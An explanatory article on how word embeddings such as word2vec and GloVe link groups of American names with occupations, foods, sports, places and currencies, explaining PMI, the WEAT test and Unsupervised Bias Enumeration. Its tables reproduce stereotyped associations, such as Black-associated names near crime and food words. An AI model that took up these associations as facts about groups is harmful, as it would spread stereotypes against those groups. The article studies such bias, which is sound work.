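# Stereotyped associations between groups and occupations, sports, foods, places and currencies in word embeddings

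## How does a word embedding come to link a group of people with a job or a food?

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, its vector. A program computes the vectors from a large body of text, the corpus, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Engineers have used embeddings in web search, document classification and sentiment analysis (sorting text into positive and negative), and social scientists use them to study which ideas go together in a body of writing. The two best-known methods, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector whatever sentence it appears in. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) contrasts them with newer contextual systems such as BERT, in which a word usually has more than one vector.

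People's names get vectors like any other word, and the words closest to them differ by ethnicity, religion and region. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) sorted American first names into groups by their vectors alone and listed the words closest to each group. In a word2vec embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, a group that included Kamal, Maryam and Rohan was near "saffron", "shopkeeper", "cricketer" and "rupees". A group with Miguel, Emilio and Yareli was near "tortillas", "translator" and "pesos".

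Such a link is called an association, which means that one group's words lie closer than another's to some set of words. The term is neutral and applies whether or not the link is true or harmful. Group words are words that mark a group, such as "Kamal" or "Muslim". Attribute words, such as "shopkeeper", are the words whose closeness to group words a researcher tests.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

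The most closely studied version of word2vec is called skip-gram with negative sampling. It goes through the corpus one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours inside a small window. Each neighbour is called a "context" of the central word. With a window of three words on either side, the sentence "Rohan paid forty rupees" yields the pairs (Rohan, paid), (Rohan, forty) and (Rohan, rupees) for the central word "Rohan". Every word has two vectors, $\vec w$ for when it is the central word and $\vec c$ for when it is a context.

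For each pair the program takes the dot product $\vec w\cdot\vec c$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a probability that the pair really came from the corpus. Since this pair did, the program shifts both vectors slightly to raise the probability. It also draws $k$ contexts at random and shifts the vectors to lower the probability for those made-up pairs. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, write the quantity to maximise for one observed pair as

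$$\log \sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c) + k\cdot \mathbb{E}_{c_N}\left[\log \sigma(-\vec w\cdot\vec c_N)\right]$$

where $c_N$ is a randomly drawn context. At the end, users normally keep the word vectors and ignore the context vectors.

GloVe does the counting first. It builds a matrix $X$ whose entry $X_{ij}$ is a weighted count of how often word $j$ occurs near word $i$, then searches for vectors $w_i$ and $u_j$ and constants $b_i$ and $c_j$ that make

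$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^T u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

as small as possible. The weight $f$ gives common pairs more say, up to a cap. Neither method has any input besides which words stand near which. There is no dictionary and no list of nationalities.

### Why a name lands near "rupees"

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec's training aims, without anybody having designed it so, at an older statistic called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if words fell on the page at random:

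$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Here $\#(w,c)$ is the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ are the totals for the word and the context, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs in the corpus. Take an invented corpus of 10,000 pairs:

| Word | near "rupees" | near "Mumbai" | near "Denver" | near "said" | all its pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
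| Rohan | 8 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Greg | 1 | 2 | 16 | 80 | 400 |
| rupees | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| all words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Rohan accounts for one pair in a hundred, and so does the context "rupees". Chance alone would put them together 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 time. They occur together 8 times, so the PMI is log 8, which is 3 in base 2. Rohan stands near "said" much more often, 20 times, but "said" is everywhere and chance would already give 10, so that PMI is only 1. Doing the same for every cell gives:

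| Word | "rupees" | "Mumbai" | "Denver" | "said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohan | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Greg | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| rupees | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The connection with word2vec is easiest to see as a tug of war over one dot product. Each of the 8 real sightings of Rohan with "rupees" pulls the product up. The random draws produce that pair about $k$ times in all, and each draw pushes the product down. Levy and Goldberg set the derivative to zero to find where the two forces balance, and the answer is

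$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes vectors long enough for every dot product to take its ideal value independently of the rest. Real vectors are far too short for that. In their Wikipedia experiment, the vocabulary had 189,533 words, and the vectors had between 100 and 1,000 entries. Training can therefore only approximate the ideal values, and it does so most closely for frequent pairs. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later derived the same matrix without the assumption. GloVe belongs to the same family of methods. *Why So Down?* (2019) cites a finding that GloVe's constants $b_i$ and $c_j$ closely track the logarithms of word counts, and subtracting those from a logged pair count leaves something close to PMI.

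So far this only ties Rohan's word vector to the *context* vector of "rupees". What researchers compare in practice is two word vectors, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{cosine}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the entries of the two lists. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With the rows of the second table as vectors, the cosine is 11/14, or 0.79, for Rohan and "rupees" and −0.68 for Greg and "rupees".

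Much of that closeness comes from company the two words share. Suppose Rohan had never once stood beside "rupees". The PMI for that cell would be the logarithm of zero, minus infinity, so a common repair is to replace all negative and missing values with 0. On the repaired table the cosine between Rohan and "rupees" is 0.89 with the eight joint sightings and still 0.74 without them, because both words keep turning up near "Mumbai". A name can therefore end up beside a currency, a dish or a job that no sentence in the corpus ever connected with it. (Levy and Goldberg are careful here. They call it intuitive that words with similar contexts get similar vectors, and add that they know of no formal proof that the training guarantees it.)

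### Measuring the link

A single cosine similarity, such as 0.3 between a name and "janitor", is hard to interpret. The standard solution is to compare sets of words, a method that comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words as fast as they can, and they sort faster when two categories that share a key seem to them to belong together. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan kept the IAT's word lists but replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

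A WEAT takes two equal-sized sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In tests about people the targets are often names, though in some the group words serve as attributes. Each target word gets an association score, its average cosine with $A$ minus its average cosine with $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

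The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in units of the standard deviation over all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

A toy case with vectors of two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let $A$ hold only "saffron", with vector (1, 0), and $B$ only "beef", with vector (0, 1). The names have invented vectors too:

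| Name | Set | Vector | Cosine with "saffron" | Cosine with "beef" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohan | X | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Kamal | X | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Keith | Y | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Stan | Y | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The averages are 0.44 and −0.44, a gap of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.58, so $d$ is about 1.52. That is far above 0.8, which counts as large by the conventions for human experiments. However, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the same work, that the scale stops at 2.

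To check whether the gap could be luck, the permutation test pools the four names, splits them into two pairs in every possible way, and counts how often a split separates the scores at least as well as the real one. There are six splits. The real one gives a difference in summed scores of 1.76, the next best (Rohan and Keith against Kamal and Stan) gives 0.96, and the rest give zero or less. Only the real split reaches 1.76, so $p$ is 1/6, the smallest value possible with four names. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 splits, so small $p$-values become possible.

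The measure is relative. In the example, Kamal is fairly close to "beef", at 0.60, but the final number doesn't show this. A large $d$ can come from one group's closeness to $A$, from the other group's distance from $A$, or from either group's position relative to $B$.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a ready-made GloVe embedding built from 840 billion words of web text. These are their results for race and gender:

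| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set | Effect size in GloVe | p | Effect size in people (IAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American vs African American names | pleasant vs unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.17 |
| The same contrast, names from a hiring experiment | pleasant vs unpleasant, long list | 16 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | none |
| The same contrast, names from a hiring experiment | pleasant vs unpleasant, short list | 16 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | none |
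| Male vs female names | career vs family | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Mathematics vs arts | male vs female terms | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| Science vs arts | male vs female terms | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.47 |

In the hiring experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and found that European American names were 50% more likely to bring an interview. Caliskan and colleagues read their own result as support for the idea that implicit bias plays a part in such decisions. The support is indirect, because their test measures how close the names lie to words like "joy" and "agony", not hiring decisions. Caliskan and colleagues also warn that the last two effect-size columns are not on the same scale, because the subjects are people in an IAT and words in a WEAT.

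All three race tests measure associations with pleasantness, so they bear on prejudice, a negative attitude to a group, and reveal little about stereotypes, which are widely shared beliefs linking a group with a trait, role or habit. To test for links with jobs or foods, a researcher has to swap in other attribute words. The format makes this easy, which probably explains much of its success. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists applications to clinical notes, court proceedings and two centuries of historical text, though its own subject is how the geometry of an embedding can distort the cosines.

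### Names and labels

Every such test needs words to stand for the groups, and there are two kinds to choose from. Both have faults.

Names are useful because they occur in ordinary sentences about individuals, where the writer is usually not discussing ethnicity. But names also reflect age and sex. One of Swinger and colleagues' groups of names includes Janice, Jeanette and Mattie; it is 98% female and 84% white, with an average birth year of 1968. Another includes Kayla, Aislynn and Kaylei; it is 78% female and 95% white, with an average birth year of 1993. Words near the first group include "grandkids", "knitting" and "registered nurse", and words near the second include "seventh grader" and "freshman". Age accounts for most of that contrast. The group with Kamal and Rohan is 65% female, with an average birth year of about 1991, while the one with Keith and Stan is 4% female, with an average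 birth year of about 1976. Any difference between these two groups therefore mixes ethnicity with sex and a fifteen-year age gap. Names also hint at social class, since richer and poorer parents choose different names, and at country, which matters a great deal for currencies.

Caliskan and colleagues could use only 32 of the 50 African American names in the original IAT because the others were too rare in the corpus, so their result covers only the more common African American names. They deleted European American names at random to keep the sets equal.

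Labels such as "Hispanic", "Muslim" or "black" identify a group more clearly than names do and aren't tied to a birth year, but the words can have other meanings. A static embedding gives each spelling a single vector, so the vector for "black" combines uses about people with uses about coffee, ice and ink, and the one for "white" combines people with paint and wine. Names have this problem too, but an ambiguous name is easier to remove than a label like "black", which is hard to drop from a study of Black Americans. Swinger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise name-like vectors and removed the least name-like fifth of their names, including May and Virginia.

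Writers also use group labels when group membership is the subject or seems worth mentioning, and they often leave the majority unlabeled. In the Google News embedding, "blacks" falls into the same cluster as "segregation" and "lynching", which reflects journalism and history about Black Americans as a group rather than reports of individuals' daily lives. Labels and names can give different results for that reason alone. The test files for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) include versions of five of the original WEATs that replace names with labels or labels with names, so anyone who suspects that a result depends on that choice can run both.

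### Tracing an association to its documents

If this account is right, removing the right training text should change an association. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Their main corpus was about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Their main example was the association of male words with science and female words with the arts, which had a WEAT effect size of 1.14 in their GloVe embeddings.

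Retraining the embedding 1.4 million times, leaving out one article each time, was not feasible. Instead, the researchers subtracted an article's word counts from the GloVe matrix, estimated how far the vectors of the WEAT words would move if everything else stayed fixed, and recomputed the effect size. To check the estimates, they removed batches of articles and retrained the embedding. They used batches because two training runs on identical text already differ by more than the effect of one article. Estimated and actual changes agreed closely, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985 in every setting.

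Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. Without the top 10,000, under 1% of the corpus, the effect in word2vec also fell from 1.35 to 0.11, even though word2vec was not used to choose the articles. Removing random batches of 10,000 articles made no significant difference.

Most of the influential articles make sense to a human reader. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new Academy of Sciences members, nearly all men, were among those that strengthened the link between men and science. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so the indirect route in the "Mumbai" example operates in real corpora too. It can account for most of the effect. Brunet and colleagues found that in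 a second corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, removing ten articles picked by their effect on a plain PMI table cut the effect size by 4%, while removing ten picked by the full method cut it by 40%.

Many of the influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. Rare words have few contexts, so a handful of documents can shift their vectors a long way and change the WEAT average. The 0.07% result therefore partly reflects the rarity of these two words rather than the newspaper's treatment of women. Brunet and colleagues did not test ethnicity, but most first names are much rarer than "hers", so associations built on names should be at least as fragile, especially in smaller corpora. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends this kind of tracing to a WEAT on race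 and pleasantness.

### Four things an association can reflect

Training uses only counts of how often words appear near each other, so a true report, a slur, a quotation and a denial all add to the same count. At least four different things can raise a count.

One source of these links is the base rate, the actual share of a group in a job or activity. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by their closeness to female rather than male terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. For names that both sexes use, the same kind of score had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name. Embeddings can evidently reflect base rates with some accuracy, at least for gender.

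Shared belief is another source of these links. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles and found obesity close to words for women, illness, low social class and immorality. There are statistics on how obesity relates to illness and class, but no survey of body weight could show that it is immoral, so that link has to come from how people think and write about fat. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster also propose the embedding as a model of how a reader picks up such beliefs from the news without any article stating them outright.

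Associations also depend on what writers choose to mention. The glass-ceiling article describes women's disadvantage in astronomy, yet it moved female words closer to science in the embedding because it used them near each other. Associations from crime reporting are harder to interpret. In the Google News embedding, "aggravated robbery" and "felonious assault" lie near a group of names that includes Dashaun, Jamell and Demetrius. Newspapers print the names of suspects but don't list the people who committed no robbery. The count behind that association combines the effects of who commits crimes, whom the police arrest, which arrests editors think worth a story and what all of these people believe, and no operation on the vectors can separate these effects.

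The last source of these links is which countries' newspapers are in the corpus. Swinger and colleagues took their first names from US Social Security records and their surnames from the US census, yet the words nearby are often foreign. "Gardai", the Irish word for police officers, is near Murphy, Nagle and Igoe; "loonie", the Canadian dollar, is near Gauthier and Lafrance; "gilts", British government bonds, is near Burgess and Hatton; and "mediapersons", Indian English for journalists, is near Lal and Vora. Americans called Murphy generally have no dealings with the gardai, but Google News carried Irish papers, which mention many Murphys. The association between Rohan and rupees seems to have the same cause. It is good evidence that the corpus held a lot of Indian news, but almost no evidence about Americans called Rohan, who are paid in dollars.

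Telling the four causes apart requires information from outside the embedding. A census can help check the first, a survey of opinions the second, and a corpus from a single country the last. The third, what writers leave out, is the hardest to check because nobody records it.

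## How can group associations be found without choosing the groups in advance?

A WEAT can only find associations that somebody thought to look for, because a researcher chooses the groups and the words used to compare them. Swinger and colleagues give caste as an example, since a researcher in the United States may never think to compare Indian surnames with each other. Testing everything by hand is also impractical, because twelve groups make 66 pairs, and each pair would need its own word lists for food, jobs, sports and every other topic.

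An alternative, Unsupervised Bias Enumeration (UBE), needs only an embedding and a list of names. It sorts the names into groups, sorts ordinary words into topics, and lists the words in each topic that lie unusually close to each group. "Unsupervised" means that nobody labels the names as Black, Hispanic or female. People still choose the list of names, the number of groups (12 in the main experiment), the number of topics (64) and the number of words to report for each group and topic (3).

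### Sorting the names and the words

Swinger and colleagues took first names from US Social Security records of births between 1938 and 2017. They kept the names with at least 1,000 births, which cover more than 99% of the people in the data. They then removed names missing from the embedding and names like "May" that usually mean something else, which left about 6,340 names for the Google News embedding.

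Each name counts once, however many people have it. American girls' names are more varied than boys' names, so most names on the list are female. Swinger and colleagues also tried drawing names in proportion to how many people have them, which balanced the sexes but made the groups less interesting. The groups then split mostly by sex and age, and one could consist entirely of people named Michael.

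UBE scales every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and then runs K-means++, a standard clustering method. The method starts from 12 names that tend to lie far apart and groups every other name with the nearest of them. It then moves each group's centre to the average of the group's members, reassigns every name to the nearest centre, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns 12 groups whether or not the names fall naturally into 12.

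The same method sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 categories, averaging about 470 words each. UBE skips words that are more common with a capital letter, such as "john". The categories have no labels, but a reader can easily recognise food, occupations and sport among them. Swinger and colleagues write that they had not known beforehand that names and words would cluster so meaningfully.

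### Comparing more than two groups

The original WEAT sets one group of names against another of the same size. Among 12 groups of different sizes, no group has a natural opposite, so UBE compares each one with the average of them all. Swinger and colleagues generalise the WEAT to $n$ groups of names $X_1,\ldots,X_n$, with a set of words $A_i$ for each group:

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\overline{X}_i-\mu\right)\cdot\left(\overline{A}_i-\overline{\mathcal{A}}\right)$$

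Here $\overline{X}_i$ is the average vector of the names in group $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of the $n$ group averages. The vector $\overline{A}_i$ is the average for the group's words, and $\overline{\mathcal{A}}$ is the average for all attribute words. The value is large when each group differs from the average group in the same direction as its words differ from the average word.

With two groups of equal size, the formula gives the old test again, apart from a constant. The difference in summed scores equals $2|X_1|$ times $g$, where $|X_1|$ is the number of names in a group. In the toy example with Rohan, Kamal, Keith and Stan, the difference was 1.76 with two names on each side, so $g$ is 1.76/4, or 0.44. (With only one group, $\mu$ has to be the average of all names, because otherwise the first bracket would always be zero.)

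This choice of $\mu$ gives every group the same weight, although the groups in the Google News embedding range from 125 to 895 names. Ten of the 12 groups are majority white according to the name statistics, so the "average group" is largely a blend of white Americans' names. A group scores highly for whatever sets it apart from that blend. The group with Randall, Dashiell and Jordan apparently differs little from it, since the group has no significant association in any of the 12 strongest tests.

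### Picking the words

Within each category, UBE first gives every word to a single name group, the one whose names have the highest average cosine with it. This stops two groups from ending up with the same word. From the words that a group has received, UBE then picks the three with the highest value of

$$\left(\overline{X}_i-\mu\right)\cdot\left(\overline{w}-\overline{A}_j\right)$$

where $\overline{w}$ is the word's vector at length 1 and $\overline{A}_j$ now stands for the average vector of category $j$.

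The score is easier to follow with average cosines. Take the word's average cosine with the group and subtract its average over all the groups. Then subtract the same difference for the category as a whole. Here is an invented food category of six words, with three groups:

| Word | Kamal, Rohan | Miguel, Emilio | Keith, Stan | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saffron | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
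| sweets | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| tortillas | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| salsa | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| beer | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| dinner | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| whole category | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

"Saffron" goes to Kamal and Rohan, because 0.20 is the highest number in its row. That is 0.10 above the word's average. The category as a whole is 0.01 below its own average for this group, so the score is 0.10 − (−0.01) = 0.11. The same arithmetic gives:

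| Word | Goes to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| saffron | Kamal, Rohan | 0.11 |
| sweets | Kamal, Rohan | 0.06 |
| tortillas | Miguel, Emilio | 0.09 |
| salsa | Miguel, Emilio | 0.06 |
| beer | Keith, Stan | 0.11 |
| dinner | Keith, Stan | 0.03 |

UBE finds the words that distinguish a group from the others, which need not be the words closest to it. If it reported one word per group, it would report "saffron", "tortillas" and "beer". It would not report "dinner", even though "dinner" is closer to Keith and Stan than "beer" is and closer to Kamal and Rohan than "saffron" is, because "dinner" is about equally close to all the groups.

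Giving each word to only one group also hides some associations. The Google News embedding has two groups with a large share of Black Americans' names, one mostly female (Latisha, Takiyah) and one mostly male (Dashaun, Jamell). A word close to both can appear under only one of them, and the other's entry may be left blank. Swinger and colleagues note that users who want repeated words can skip this step.

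### What a significant result means

The best three words out of several hundred will appear strongly associated with a group of names even if the names and words are unrelated. The WEAT's permutation test doesn't account for this, because it treats the word lists as fixed in advance. UBE needs a test that repeats the selection on scrambled data.

The scrambling is a random rotation of the names relative to the words, like turning a transparent sheet of names over a sheet of words with the two pinned together at the centre. Names that were close together stay close together, and so do words, but which names lie near which words becomes random. UBE does this 10,000 times in 300 dimensions. After each rotation it picks the best words again and records their score. The $p$-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real embedding, with a small correction that keeps it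 from ever being zero.

For this test, UBE compares the three words with the average of all the words rather than the average of their category, so if the whole category is associated with a group, that association counts too.

Twelve groups and 64 categories make up to 768 separate tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 38 of them would pass by luck alone. Swinger and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which puts the $p$-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

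$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha$$

where $k$ is its place in the order, $N$ is the number of tests and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Everything up to that place counts as significant. The aim is that on average no more than 5% of the reported associations are false alarms. In the Google News embedding 235 associations passed, which puts the cutoff at about 0.015 if all 768 tests went in, and allows for roughly 12 false alarms. In two embeddings trained on web text, 160 passed with fastText (a successor to word2vec) and 442 with GloVe. The tests are not independent, since they share the same names and compete for the same words, so the 5% is better read as approximate.

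However, a false alarm here means only that the test finds an association when the names and words point in unrelated directions. A small $p$-value rules out only that possibility. Nobody who knows how embeddings work would have believed it anyway, because the names and words come from the same sentences, and almost any regular pattern in those sentences would make their directions related.

A shared country is one such pattern. Indian news in the corpus can make the link between Rohan and rupees significant even if no text expresses an opinion about Indians. The age of people named Kayla can likewise explain the link between Kayla and "seventh grader". The link between Dashaun and "aggravated robbery" is also significant and raises a much more serious worry about prejudice, but that worry comes from what people know about crime reporting and race in America, not from the $p$-value.

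A small $p$-value also does not mean that an association is strong. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about 0.06 above or below zero. Because chance alignments are this weak, even a fairly weak real association can exceed them and have a small $p$-value. To rule out competing explanations for an association, a researcher would have to change the training data, for instance by training the embedding only on American newspapers and checking whether an association with an Indian name remains.

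### Who is in the name groups

These are the 12 groups from the Google News embedding. Swinger and colleagues added the statistics afterwards, and UBE did not use them.

| Example names | Names in group | Female | Average birth year | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda, Renee, Zoe | 586 | 98% | 1983 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 89% |
| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | 845 | 98% | 1968 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 84% |
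| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | 697 | 89% | 1978 | 48% | 3% | 1% | 47% |
| Mia, Keva, Hillary | 563 | 85% | 1982 | 10% | 9% | 11% | 69% |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 895 | 78% | 1993 | 2% | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 317 | 65% | 1991 | 7% | 4% | 32% | 56% |
| Daniela, Lucien, Marko | 396 | 59% | 1985 | 4% | 9% | 4% | 83% |
| Miguel, Violeta, Yareli | 582 | 56% | 1986 | 2% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
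| Yael, Moses, Shai | 125 | 40% | 1989 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| Randall, Dashiell, Jordan | 437 | 27% | 1981 | 10% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | 398 | 5% | 1984 | 32% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| Keith, Gabe, Stan | 499 | 4% | 1976 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 86% |

UBE picks each group's example names so that their average lies as close as possible to the average of the whole group, rather than at random. The examples may therefore make a group look more uniform than it is, although one group's five examples include Marygrace alongside Latisha and Tyrique.

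The group with Miguel is the clearest ethnic group by these statistics, at 70% Hispanic. The most Hispanic groups in the other embeddings are similar, at 65% in fastText and 67% in GloVe, but in fastText Hispanic names split into a female group and a male one.

The group with Yael is evidently Israeli, but only to someone who recognises the names. The statistics have no category for Israelis or Jews, so the group looks like any other that is 79% White. In Microsoft's blog post about the project, *What are the biases in my data?*, one of UBE's designers describes being surprised to find the group, because there are so few Jewish people. It included the names of several of the designer's relatives. This group is the best argument for not choosing the groups in advance, since a researcher listing American minorities by size could easily have left it out.

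The groups with the most Black names are much more mixed. The one that includes Dashaun and Jamell is only 32% Black and 59% White, which seems odd given those names. This is probably partly due to the statistics.

Swinger and colleagues give no source for the racial shares of first names, and Microsoft's post mentions only US government sources. The likeliest source is a list that Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. According to Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, it was the only public dataset on the race of Americans by first name before their own. Tzioumis counted the names on 2007 and 2010 mortgage applications. Mortgage applicants are not a cross-section of the country: 82.3% of those on the list are White and 4.2% are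 Black. Rosenman and colleagues compared the list with voter records from six Southern states and concluded that it may put the Black share of a given name too low. (Their own figures may err slightly in the other direction.)

*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* describes a simple correction that multiplies each racial group's count by the ratio of its share of the census to its share of the mortgage data. This raises the counts for Black Americans, who were about 12% of the population in 2010, almost threefold and lowers those for White Americans, who were about 64%, by a fifth. For a single name with the same shares as the Dashaun group, the correction would raise the Black share from 32% to about 60%. The average for the whole group would rise by less, because names used almost entirely by Black people or almost entirely by White people would barely change.

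The mortgage list also has 4,250 first names, against UBE's 6,340. If it is the source, at least 2,090 of UBE's names had no racial data, and these would mostly be rare. Tzioumis generally left out names with fewer than 30 applicants, which would exclude many unusual names of people too young to have bought a house by 2010.

Another part of the explanation is that first names are a poor guide to who is Black. Tzioumis checked the list against 20,000 applicants from 2012. Half of the Hispanic applicants had a first name whose bearers are at least 65% Hispanic, but most Black applicants had one whose bearers are less than 20% Black. A group built from first names can therefore represent Hispanic Americans far better than Black Americans, most of whom have names like those of white Americans. Any associations UBE finds near Dashaun and Jamell concern distinctive names that a minority of Black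 Americans have.

Better statistics on first names by race and Hispanic origin became available in April 2026, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). The 2020 census is the first since 1990 to provide any data on first names. The bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers 53,615 first names, enough to recompute the table above without relying on mortgage data.

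### Groups that the method misses

Swinger and colleagues found no first-name group that represents a sizeable part of the Asian American population, no matter how many groups they asked for. The group that includes Kamal and Rohan comes closest, at 32% Asian, but it seems to combine South Asian names with Muslim names from elsewhere. No group represents Americans of Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese descent.

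Swinger and colleagues suggest that naming customs are the reason, citing Wu's *They Call Me Bruce, But They Won't Call Me Bruce Jones* (1999), which describes how Asian Americans often took American first names but seldom Anglo surnames. Among Japanese American graduates of the University of Hawaii, 19% had American first names in 1926, 31% in 1936 and 61% in 1946. Of 237 Chinese American men in a wartime air service squadron, 71% had an American first name or adopted one later. Wu's evidence on more recent decades is thinner and rests largely on interviews with 28 Asian Americans living or studying in Indiana, among whom second-generation Chinese Americans were overrepresented. The general pattern is still enough to explain the gap, because a Korean American called Christina Kim shares her first name with many white Americans, and an embedding has only one vector for that name.

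The choice of data probably widened the gap. Wu found that immigrants were the least likely to take American names, and Social Security birth records leave out people born abroad. The Asian Americans with the most distinctive first names are therefore the most likely to be missing from the list.

By contrast, when Swinger and colleagues ran UBE on about 19,500 surnames from the 2010 census, one of the 12 groups was largely Asian and included Yu, Tamashiro, Heng, Feng and Nakamura. *What's in a Name?* (2019) also sorted names into 12 groups with K-means++, but it combined each person's first name and surname into a single vector. One of its groups also consisted mostly of Asian names.

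A group of surnames can combine people of different origins. For example, "barangay", a Philippine word for a village or city district, is among the words near the group with Mendez and Jurado. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, but the group is 80% Hispanic, so a reader would naturally take the association to be about Hispanic Americans. Another group includes Lal and Vora, which are Indian, Haddad, which is Arabic, and Mensah, which is Ghanaian. UBE could not have found differences between castes with groups this broad, even though caste was one of the reasons for building it. Asking for more groups might help, but people whose names do not set them apart, such as gay or disabled people, will never form a group.

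The groups also depend on the embedding. The Israeli group from Google News has no clear counterpart in GloVe, where the Hebrew name Yair is grouped with Amina and Safa. According to the same statistics, the most heavily Black group is 48% Black in Google News and 15% Black in GloVe. This matters because one use Swinger and colleagues propose is to treat little or no bias in the output as a reason to go ahead and use an embedding. If GloVe's groups had produced no significant associations, an engineer would still have learned very little about how the embedding represents Black Americans.

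## Which jobs, sports, foods, places and currencies lie near which names?

Swinger and colleagues list UBE's words in full only for the Google News embedding, and only for the 12 word categories with the highest total scores. Those categories contain about 85 of the embedding's 235 significant associations, so the words below are the strongest results rather than a random sample.

Here are nine of the 12 groups of first names in five of the categories. A dash means that UBE found nothing significant.

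| Names | Food | Jobs | Sport | Places | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | saffron, halal, sweets | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer | leftarm spinner, dayers, leg spinner | locality, mosque, slum | dirhams, lakhs, rupees |
| Miguel, Violeta, Yareli | tortillas, salsa, tequila | translator, interpreter, smuggler | – | – | pesos, remittances, gross receipts |
| Yael, Moses, Shai | kosher, hummus, bagel | – | – | synagogues, constructions, hilltop | shekels, settlements, corpus |
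| Daniela, Lucien, Marko | mozzarella, foie gras, caviar | – | – | prefecture, chalet, sauna | rubles, kronor, roulette |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | fried chicken, crawfish, grams | cab driver, jailer, schoolboy | cornerback, tailback, wide receiver | apartment complex, barbershop, nightclub | – |
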